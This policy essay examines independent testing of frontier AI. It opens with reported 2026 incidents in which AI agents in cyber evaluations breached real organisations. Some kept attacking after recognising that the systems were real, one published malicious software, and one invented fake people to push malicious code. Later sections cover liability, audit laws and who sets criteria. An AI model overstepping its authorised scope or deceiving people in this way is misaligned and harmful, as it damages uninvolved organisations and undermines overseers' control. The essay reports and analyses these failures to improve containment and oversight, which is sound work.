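After OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 runs of its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs, the earliest in April. Irregular supplied the test environment, and Anthropic wrote the instructions, which told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were online, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular.

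In the most serious case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. In the second case, Mythos 5 put a malicious software package online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, which the model then broke into. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it worked out that the target was real. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

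OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had also attacked a real website that shared its name with a fictional target. Irregular, which ran the test, had found no effect beyond the site's own data. In the same week, Meta confirmed a breach of one company, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May, during another of Irregular's tests. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google had seen no need for a public announcement because the model stopped each time it recognised a real system and the companies came to no harm. That reflects well on Gemini, but other developers and evaluators could still have learned from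 the accident.

The accident at AISI happened between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet so that they could use the tools a human attacker would have, and had switched off the developers' filters. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to win approval for it. The project's maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that harm was sometimes narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

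| Developer | Who ran the test | Who configured it | Known harm | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic, with Irregular | Irregular supplied the environment and Anthropic the instructions | Three organisations breached; credentials taken; 15 systems ran a malicious package | Anthropic, 30 July |
| OpenAI | Irregular | Irregular | One website breached | OpenAI, 4 August |
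| Meta | Irregular | Irregular | One company breached | Meta, early August |
| Google | Irregular | Irregular | Three companies breached; no damage, according to Google | Google, 18 September, after a press report |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | AISI | AISI, which allowed internet access on purpose | None found from the attempts on real people and organisations | AISI, early August |

In AISI's test, Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), taking 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 1 of its 35 runs, taking the other two. These are poor estimates of how often each model would misbehave by itself, because agents found and reused accounts and instructions that others had left online. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible. An evaluator that tests several companies' models at once therefore has to keep them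 apart, a problem that a developer testing only its own models doesn't have.

### Was outsourcing the cause?

Outsourcing contributed to the accidents at Irregular. In Anthropic's case, one company wrote the instructions, another supplied the machines, and neither checked that the instructions matched the machines. Anthropic says either company could have tested for internet access beforehand or watched the logs while the tests ran. A developer that did both jobs could make the same mistake, but it would not have to rely on another company's understanding of the set-up.

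The attack on Hugging Face began in a test that OpenAI ran itself, so outsourcing doesn't explain it. Outsourcing doesn't explain a later failure at OpenAI either. Jaspreet Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that an internal research model exploited a misconfiguration in September to get limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October.

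The published numbers cannot show whether outside tests are more dangerous than in-house ones. Anthropic found trouble in about 1 run in 23,500, and AISI in about 1 in 12. But AISI gave its agents internet access and a very hard task, whereas Anthropic searched a large collection of different tests. Both figures also come from tests involving an outside organisation, so neither covers tests that a developer runs alone.

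The accidents had other causes in common. The testers had removed safeguards from capable agents, given them difficult goals, and failed to watch them closely enough. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in AISI's instructions also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Yet agents sometimes broke the limits set for them even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

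How much the models are to blame is harder to settle. Anthropic considers its three cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models that everything they could reach was simulated. That is a fair defence of the early part of each run, but a weak one for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that a system was real. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. It concludes that containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect the limits of a test.

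### What changed afterwards

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review found the first suspicious records, and later resumed the external ones. It also temporarily halted some training, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an automatically generated summary. Anthropic promised to monitor its tests continuously and check its suppliers more rigorously.

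OpenAI announced a review of its rules for outside tests. The review would cover how the company identifies the riskiest tests and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also cover isolation, monitoring, when to stop a test, and whom to notify after an accident.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and said on 1 October that it could resume most of its work. It reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it has tightened its controls on internet access, introduced monitoring during tests, and reassessed how it designs them. Its staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default in these exercises.

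Three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, have since published similar voluntary advice. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends that testers limit agents to an approved list of network addresses and restrict communication between agents. It also says testers should expect agents to find any weakness in the set-up, and should be able to shut them down quickly. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices also call for a risk assessment before a test, and for the organisation's leaders to be satisfied before the test starts or resumes.

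*Securing AI testing environments* (2026), guidance from the Australian government, warns testers not to rely only on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards. This is a useful corrective to Anthropic's suggestion that stating more clearly which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Clearer instructions take little effort and are worth having, but some of AISI's agents overstepped even though their instructions named several systems as out of scope.

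Tighter isolation can make a model look less capable than it would be when used by real attackers, who have internet access. As a compromise, evaluators can limit the agent to an approved list of addresses, so it can still download the tools it needs. This won't reproduce everything a determined attacker could do, and an evaluator should report that limit with the score.

### One firm's mistake, several clients

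Four competing developers used the same supplier, Irregular, and its faulty environment affected all of them. The fault went unnoticed from at least April until late July. If each developer had used a different supplier, one supplier's mistake would probably have affected only one developer.

A shared supplier can also spread a warning quickly. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and Irregular alerted OpenAI two days later. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Irregular says that it told all the affected developers in late July. Google and Meta could therefore benefit from Anthropic's search.

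Irregular has told the public much less. It declined to say whether the problem had affected any other clients. In August it published findings from its own investigation, but used words such as "several" and "a handful" instead of giving a total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said the text contained "a lot of marketing spin", according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He also complained that it named nobody responsible for the repairs and gave outsiders no way to check them.

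Irregular argued that the cases were not really separate because they came from a single test scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three incidents involved a different scenario. Even if one configuration error caused them all, the models broke into separate companies.

SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary written for buyers of these tests, proposes giving clients the right to find out whether a fault later discovered in the evaluator's system had affected their own tests. The evaluator would need to keep a record of each test, like the records software teams keep of which version and configuration they ran and who approved it. If Irregular had kept such records, it could have searched them for every run that used the faulty configuration. The right would help only paying clients, so the companies that the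 models attacked would need a separate promise that they would be notified.

Developers could also use more than one evaluator for the most important tests, but this would cost more, and specialists in advanced hacking are scarce. It would be easier to have a second firm inspect the first firm's testing environment before a dangerous test begins.

### Leaks, and how to make access safer

Giving an outside evaluator more access increases what could be stolen from it. Someone who breaks into a testing firm might find an unreleased model, a list of its weaknesses, or a record of how it answered dangerous questions. A firm with several developers as clients is a more attractive target.

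Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examine these dangers in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for RUSI, a British defence think tank. They drew on workshops and interviews with 39 experts, including people from frontier developers. Google, one of the companies that will have to grant access, helped fund the project.

The paper sorts the security risks into seven categories:

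- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen or misused credentials
- access that continues after it should have ended.

Hurel and colleagues then match these risks with six types of access, which range from querying a model to working with its internals, its training data or the computers it runs on. They rate the severity of each combination, which helps the two sides choose precautions in proportion to the danger. An evaluator who only queries the model would not need the same controls as one who can read its internals.

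The precautions are technical, procedural or contractual, and the paper assigns each to the developer, the evaluator or both. They follow familiar security principles. Evaluators get only the access and data their task requires, and lose it when the work ends. Both sides also "assume breach", planning as if an attacker had already got in.

This is a sensible way to divide responsibility, and Anthropic and Irregular lacked a clear division when each misunderstood what the other had set up. But the paper appeared in May, before the accidents became public, and its list has no separate category for a model that attacks strangers during a test. Testers could extend the last principle to cover this by assuming the model will reach the internet and checking continuously whether it has.

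Limiting evaluators to the data they need can hide evidence, as METR's incomplete first set of records in the Hugging Face case showed. A developer could instead let evaluators search widely on its premises while strictly controlling what they take away.

Evaluators' findings can also be dangerous to publish. Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript but held back the others to protect the organisations its models had breached. It planned to let METR see all the transcripts. That arrangement would give readers an independent check without publishing the weaknesses of companies that never agreed to take part.

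### Who is liable, and whom would a safe harbour protect?

The organisations that these models attacked had not consented, unlike a company that hires someone to break into its own systems. The Record notes that the accidents could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws, and that it was unclear whether any authority had opened an investigation. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Irregular did not answer The Record's questions about possible legal action.

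A victim may struggle to decide whom to sue. Suppose a company spends $200,000 repairing the damage from such a test. The developer can say that the evaluator left the machine online, and the evaluator can say that the developer gave the model misleading instructions. Their contract may be confidential. Anthropic said it would fix its testing as if it alone were responsible. That is a good attitude for preventing another accident, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to paying anyone.

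Developers and evaluators could settle much of this in their contracts by stating who checks the isolation, who may stop the test, who informs victims and who compensates them. OpenAI's list of subjects for its review includes the first three in some form, but not compensation.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive of the security company Mitiga, argues that the American practices also neglect outsiders. He says that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of one breach. His company would benefit if potential victims spent more on security. He is also somewhat unfair to the agencies, since one of their ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties, but the practices are voluntary, so a victim cannot use them to demand an answer.

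Researchers who look for flaws without a contract face a different legal problem. A developer's terms of use may forbid attacks on its safeguards, so a researcher who reports a weakness risks losing her account or being sued. A legal safe harbour would protect testers who act in good faith and follow stated rules. A developer can offer one by promising not to sue them or close their accounts, or a legislature can enact one.

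The usual worry is that criminals would claim to be researchers. A safe harbour can reduce this risk by requiring testers to avoid other people's data, promptly report what they find, and give the developer time to fix it before they publish. These rules would also begin to provide the reporting procedure that Nicholas Carlini found missing in 2024.

A developer can give up only its own legal claims. It cannot consent on behalf of a company that its model attacks by accident, so its promise would not have protected Irregular from the owners of the breached systems. A law could also shield testers from those owners' claims, but then people who never agreed to a test would bear the losses it caused. It would be fairer to protect careful testers from prosecution if they report an accident at once, and to leave victims free to claim compensation. Testers would then have less reason to hide accidents.

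### What customers may read into "tested"

A bank may read that independent experts have tested a model's hacking skills and take this as approval, although a high score would be a reason for more caution. The bank also cannot tell whether the test environment worked as intended.

A testing firm's account of a breach can be true and still reassure readers too much. Irregular wrote that it had "no evidence of a customer's systems being breached", but its customers were the AI developers, and the models had broken into other companies' systems. Woodward thought the statement was probably true as intended but potentially misleading.

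A label would be more useful if it stated the question the test was meant to answer, and if the evaluator had to correct the label publicly after finding a fault in the test. A customer who had relied on one of Irregular's spring results could then have learned in August whether that result was still valid.

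## What do laws and official agreements require?

Outside testing of frontier models still depends mostly on developers' consent. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, but only the Illinois law requires an outside check, starting in 2028. The European Union requires more, with exceptions. The table compares the main laws, proposals and agreements as of December 2026. A dash means that published accounts don't settle the point.

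| Instrument and status | Is outside testing compulsory? | Who writes the criteria? | Who picks and pays the evaluator? | Who sees the result? | What follows a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, signed 9 September 2026 | No | Verifiers propose their own methods; a state agency decides which verifiers qualify | The company, if it wants an assessment | No rule on publishing assessments | A verifier can lose its status; a court may consider the audit |
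| California AB 1405, signed 9 September 2026 | No | Recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist | The company | The audited company | An auditor can lose its registration |
| *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, California recommendations of November 2026 | It would be | The state sets baseline standards; licensed verifiers turn them into tests | State officials might assign evaluators; companies would pay | State regulators, without redactions | The state could order a shutdown in an emergency |
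| Illinois SB 315, signed 6 July 2026; audits from 2028 | An annual audit is, but a test of the model is not | The developer, on subjects that the law lists | The developer | State officials; the public gets a redacted version | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, a bill | Testing would be | – | – | – | – |
| EU AI Act with its Code of Practice, in force | Yes for companies that signed the Code, with two exceptions | The Code names the main risks; the developer decides how much risk is acceptable | The developer | The European AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on the model |
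| White House Accord, signed 29 September 2026 | No, the promise is voluntary | – | – | – | No legal penalty |

### What an Illinois auditor checks

Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, places its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 2028, each must publish a safety framework and hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*.

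Law firms have described this audit in two ways. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers to safety audits of frontier models, which sounds as if auditors will test the models themselves. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it a compliance audit, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) also describes a check on the developer's compliance.

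The more detailed accounts support the second description. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists the requirement as an audit of "safety-framework compliance". Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says developers will have to show that their risk management processes work as intended. An auditor could check both without prompting the model.

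The law requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to evaluate catastrophic risks and the measures against them. But the developer decides how much testing to promise. If the framework promises a four-week outside test of every new model, the auditor can check whether each test took place, but a promise of outside tests "where appropriate" leaves little to check.

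### Why it matters whose rules the auditor applies

Suppose a developer's framework defines a model as dangerous if it raises novices' success rate at a risky laboratory task by 50 percentage points. The company measures a rise of 40 points and releases the model. The auditor confirms from the records that staff ran the test properly and applied the published threshold, and reports that the company complied. An outside red team then finds that the model guides novices through most of the task. Both reports can be accurate, because the auditor only had to decide whether the company had followed its rule, and nobody had to decide whether 50 points was a sensible limit.

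An audit against the company's own rules therefore lets the company set and change the criteria. Illinois developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish important changes within 30 days, but they decide what to change. After Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, an auditor of this kind would have held it to a weaker promise than before.

These audits might make frameworks vaguer, because an auditor can more easily show that a developer broke a rule with an exact threshold than that it failed to provide the "appropriate" safeguards it promised. Illinois limits this by listing subjects that every framework must cover, including how the company defines its thresholds, protects its models from theft and manages the risks of using them internally. An auditor could object if a framework omitted one of these subjects, but would find it harder to object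 to a weak threshold.

Compliance audits can still find problems that tests of a model would miss. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff let a hacking test continue after a genuine warning. A red team attacking the finished model would have had no reason to look for that decision. An auditor with access to internal records might have found it, provided that OpenAI's framework included rules for responding to such warnings.

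The technology industry group TechNet objected to the audits for a different reason, fearing that Illinois would require private auditors to make highly subjective decisions, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The objection has some force, since one auditor may accept a safety argument that another would reject, but a developer can reduce the subjectivity by writing a clearer framework. Anthropic, which would have to undergo these audits, supported the bill.

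### Who picks the Illinois auditor, and what happens afterwards

Under the Illinois law, the developer hires and pays its auditor. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, the auditor may have no other financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on the result. On that description, a firm with a sales partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic would not qualify. The auditor still has an interest in winning next year's contract, the kind of incentive that distorted pollution audits in Gujarat.

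The auditor is entitled to the material it reasonably needs. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. Accounts differ on whether state officials will receive the full report, as National Law Review expects, or a redacted version, as Hunton describes. With only the redacted version, officials could not judge whether the redactions were justified.

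The state attorney general can seek fines for violations, but private citizens cannot sue under the act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The highest fine, $3 million for a repeat violation, is 0.6% of revenue for the smallest company that has to be audited and 0.015% for a company with revenue of $20 billion. A company that large would probably worry more about what customers and investors thought of a bad audit than about the fine.

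Illinois requires independent audits of large AI developers, but New York and California probably do not. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine states that neither of those two states requires one, and another firm, Latham & Watkins, says Illinois was the first state to mandate audits of large AI developers. WTOP reports that New York also requires a single independent audit when a developer becomes large enough for the law to apply, but the law firms are more likely to be right. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so a requirement in just one of them could affect how developers work everywhere.

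### California regulates the auditors first

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that set rules for auditors. Neither law requires a company to commission an audit, so the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading. One of the laws, SB 813, states explicitly in its final section that it does not impose this requirement, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary framework. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027.

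California's SB 813 creates a state credential for independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide what auditors must show to earn the credential and when they can lose it (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Grounds for losing it include conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor cybersecurity.

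The applicant proposes the benchmarks and methods it will use. The agency must consider existing standards when it judges applicants, and it must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. But the law does not require the agency to write a common test or a pass mark, so two IVOs could hold the same credential and reach different verdicts on the same model.

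Earlier drafts would have given the state a larger role. One would have created a commission to write standards for assessing AI systems. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, these would have included minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards based on emerging best practice. The legislature dropped that plan, and under the final law the state judges the verifiers, who choose the tests.

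BSA, a trade association for software companies, argued that endorsing verifiers too early could favour particular methods before the science was ready. It wanted lawmakers to establish where independent verification was necessary before creating a system to regulate verifiers. The immaturity of the science is a good reason to avoid fixing one test in law, and SB 813 avoids that. It is a weaker reason to delay rules on competence and conflicts of interest, because developers are already publishing results from outside evaluators.

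### What an audit is worth in a California court

SB 813 gives companies one legal reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A law firm writing on Mondaq calls the phrase's exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts might treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

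The first version of the bill offered much more. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a developer's model had a certificate from an approved private body, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This rebuttable presumption would have given developers a strong reason to obtain a certificate and to look for a lenient certifier.

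Under the final wording, an audit could also hurt the company that paid for it. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. In a similar future case, a developer might cite a favourable audit as evidence of care. But if the auditors had warned about weak isolation and the developer had ignored them, the other side could use the audit against the developer. A cautious legal department might therefore advise against commissioning one.

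### The auditors' registry

AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state. The law defines such an audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Testing only for jailbreaks would probably fall outside this definition, so many red-teaming firms may not have to register.

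The law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) bars auditors from checking their own earlier work, and from taking an engagement if another relationship with the company would impair their judgement. Anyone who worked at the company on the subject of an audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. Auditors may not look for a job at the company during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from accepting one for 12 months afterwards, but legislators removed that restriction, so an auditor who writes a lenient report can apply for a job at the company as soon as the audit ends.

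Licensed accountants can satisfy most of these requirements by following their own profession's rules. That makes sense for audits of procedures, where accountants have long experience. Following those rules does not show that they can judge a test of biological risk, although the rules also require competence.

The law requires every audit report to state what the auditor could not examine and what evidence was missing. The report goes to the audited company, but the law does not require the company to publish it. The state can remove a bad auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to respond. The law sets no penalty for a developer that ignores an unfavourable report.

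For frontier developers, these audits may have the same weakness as those in Illinois. California's main frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify their claims. An auditor checking compliance with SB 53 would therefore mostly check the company against its own rules. The report defends this approach as a way to gather evidence before legislators write firmer rules. Its contributors include Tino Cuéllar, who has since become an executive at Anthropic.

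### The executive order

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued an executive order to speed up their implementation. It moved the deadline for the IVO criteria from January 2028 to 1 May 2027. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives 1 December 2027 as the new deadline for the auditor registry, about 13 months earlier than the law had set. Mondaq gives May in one place and December in another, so December is the better-supported date. The ban on unregistered audits still begins in January 2029.

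The order placed no new duties on developers. It asked for expert advice on whether California should require IVOs to work on site at frontier developers, and whether IVOs should check the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers must produce. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) quotes the second proposal as calling for verification against standards that an IVO considers adequate. Under that wording, a private verifier would have had the final say on the criteria.

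### What California's November report recommends

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* recommends that the state of California set baseline standards for all frontier developers. The state's Government Operations Agency dated the report 16 November, and Governor Newsom released it two days later. Four outside experts advised the agency, including Gillian Hadfield, who designs legal systems for governing AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says developers would have to undergo independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment.

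Under California's proposal, the state would decide what developers must achieve, and licensed IVOs would turn those standards into test procedures, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency. IVOs would keep assessing the models over time and give regulators their unredacted findings.

The state's influence would depend on how precise its standards were. If a standard required developers to prevent "unreasonable" help with biological weapons, each IVO would in effect set the pass mark by deciding how many successful attacks were too many. If the standard instead set a maximum risk from a persistent attacker, IVOs would have less room to disagree, but officials would need to revise the figure as models and testing methods changed.

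The report recommends licensing outright but, according to CalMatters, only asks the state to consider assigning evaluators to developers, to keep the evaluators independent. A licence can exclude an incompetent firm, but without assignment a developer could still choose the most lenient licensed one.

Companies would continue to pay for their assessments, with a surcharge on the fees to fund CalCompute, a planned public cloud service. The surcharge would raise the price of every assessment without making evaluators more independent. If outside assessments became compulsory, a developer could not skip them to avoid the surcharge, but it might look for a cheaper and less thorough evaluator.

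The report proposes that state officials be able to order a model's shutdown if they have compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people will lose control of it. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court. This power would not cover a model that fails a test by falling short of a baseline standard but poses no imminent danger. Officials would then need a milder response, such as a deadline for repairs. The report also proposes a power to revoke licences, but it would apply to auditors.

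None of this was law in December 2026. The legislature returned to Sacramento on 7 December, when members could begin to propose bills. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but he did not mention compulsory outside tests in the remarks CalMatters quoted. Anthropic welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation without endorsing every recommendation.

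### Does the EU Code require outside evaluators?

Two documents apply in Europe, so reports disagree about whether outside evaluation is required or recommended. One of them, the EU AI Act, is binding. Its Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to document the results. It does not require the evaluators to be outsiders. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

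The Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. Except in two cases, the code's safety chapter requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to their own staff. A company that has not signed must show the European Commission that it meets the Act's obligations in another adequate way, which need not include outside evaluators.

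The first exception covers a model that is at least as safe, with respect to a particular risk, as one that has already been through the process. Because the developer makes this comparison, it could apply the exception too generously, but it must justify its reasoning to the European AI Office.

The second exception applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. This could happen often, because some fields have so few specialists. To prevent abuse, the Code requires developers to start searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that goes ahead without outside evaluators must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

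Signatories must consider four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This is probably why OpenAI's newer governance framework covers manipulation, although the company had removed persuasion from its older one. The developer still chooses the thresholds and explains why it considers a risk acceptable. An EU evaluator has to examine the model and an Illinois auditor does not, but in both places the company largely decides which results are good enough.

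Under the Code, the developer also picks its evaluator. It sends the AI Office a report on each model, with any available reports from the outside evaluators, or an explanation if there were none. For models already on the market, signatories promise to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access, and not to retaliate against those who publish their findings and follow stated rules. The promise not to retaliate is a limited form of the safe harbour that researchers have sought elsewhere.

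The Commission has stronger powers than Illinois. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so the developer would not choose the evaluator. It can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers. For the company with revenue equivalent to $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, 200 times the maximum in Illinois. The Commission would still have to show that the company had broken the Act, and a poor test score would not be enough.

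### The White House Accord and the federal bill

The US federal government has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

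The Accord has already had some practical effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its four embedded assessors in November. But another company could give outsiders much less access and still say it had an external auditor.

The FRONTIER Act would put testing requirements into federal law. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, supports the bill, and that Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called in September for a committee vote. It was still a bill in October. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

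Nearly 30 countries have also backed a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Finland's foreign ministry. Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, David Lametti, suggested that mid-sized countries and California could combine their economic influence to persuade the largest companies to follow its guidelines. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks an international system will be very hard to create until the United States has a domestic one.

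## Who should set the criteria?

The laws of 2026 deal mostly with who may check a developer. They leave the developer, or a verifier it has hired, to decide what result is good enough. Several other organisations could make that decision. The table gives rough judgements of what each candidate knows, what it stands to gain, whether the public has reason to accept its decision, and how fast it can revise a criterion when models change.

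| Candidate | Knowledge | Incentives | Legitimacy | Speed of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | Knows its own models best | Gains from an early release | Weak | Days or weeks |
| Consortium of developers | Combines several companies' experience | Every member gains from a limit it already meets | Weak | Months |
| Evaluators or their association | Know how safeguards fail, if they get enough access | Want further work and access | Moderate if independent | Weeks or months |
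| Standards bodies and government institutes | Strong on measurement | Companies can afford to dominate standards bodies; institutes need companies' cooperation | Good for methods, weaker for tolerable risk | Months for guidance, often years for formal standards |
| Legislatures and regulators | Weak without their own experts | Answer to voters, but face lobbying | Strongest | Often years for laws, less for regulators' rules |
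| Insurers | Strong on common losses, weak on rare disasters | Lose money if they underestimate a loss they cover | Weak | Usually yearly, when policies come up for renewal |

### Developers, alone or together

Singer and colleagues give a good reason to let developers write the first criteria. Officials who write detailed rules too early may lock in bad ones, but waiting too long leaves people unprotected. Under California's SB 53, officials can learn from companies' own practices before they write firmer rules.

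But the developer then sets its own limit and can move it when a new model comes close. Supporters can reply that the arrangement is temporary. Singer and colleagues themselves say that SB 53 should not be the last step. That reply would be stronger if the law specified when officials would take over.

A consortium makes it harder for one company to quietly lower its standards. OpenAI supports this approach through the Appia Foundation. The foundation's open specifications should let a business that combines one company's model with another's software rely on evidence about both.

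The members still share an interest in a limit they already meet. Suppose determined attackers get past five developers' safeguards 3%, 5%, 8%, 10% and 20% of the time. If each developer votes only for a limit it already meets, and a proposal needs four votes, the strictest limit that can pass is 10%. A developer with a strong safeguard may push for a stricter limit to embarrass its rivals, but it will lose the vote. OpenAI also wants a stronger CAISI, the American government's testing institute, so it is not proposing to leave everything to industry.

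### Evaluators

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define criteria themselves instead of confirming that a developer met its own. An evaluator that has attacked several companies' models knows which defences fail and which tests have become too easy. It can also change a test as soon as someone discovers a new attack. AEF-1 already sets out some rules that evaluators have agreed on for their own work.

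However, the evaluators are unelected and have their own interests. A firm paid by developers may prefer a lenient limit, while one that sells long, complicated tests may prefer a limit that requires such tests.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The new body would set standards for AI auditors, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. It would make evaluators more accountable, but it would need some of the same scarce experts that evaluators are trying to hire.

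### Standards bodies and government institutes

Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) bring experts together to agree on definitions and methods. This helps when two firms report different success rates because they count successes differently. OpenAI and other companies take part in ISO's work on AI.

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that standards bodies are the wrong place to settle questions of value. Their example is a 2021 ISO report on bias, which lists statistical measures of unfair treatment. Outside AI, regulators, judges and juries decide what counts as discrimination, and they are ultimately accountable to the public. Large companies can also afford to send more experts to standards meetings than anyone else. Defenders of standards bodies can reply that these are reasons to limit them to measurement, where their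 expertise is most useful.

China has shown that a standards body can set exact numerical criteria quickly when the government wants them. Hadfield and Clark describe how China's standards administration turned the 2023 rules on generative AI into tests. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Developers need at least 500 test questions of each kind.

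These limits are easy to check, but the first would be far too loose a limit on help with weapons. If a model had an independent 5% chance of answering each forbidden question, someone who asked 100 of them would have a 99.4% chance of getting at least one answer.

Government institutes can use classified information and have no product to sell. Britain founded its institute in 2023 because it believed governments should provide publicly accountable evaluations. Such institutes have since agreed on a best-practice document for outside evaluators who run automated tests with existing sets of questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued it in July 2026.

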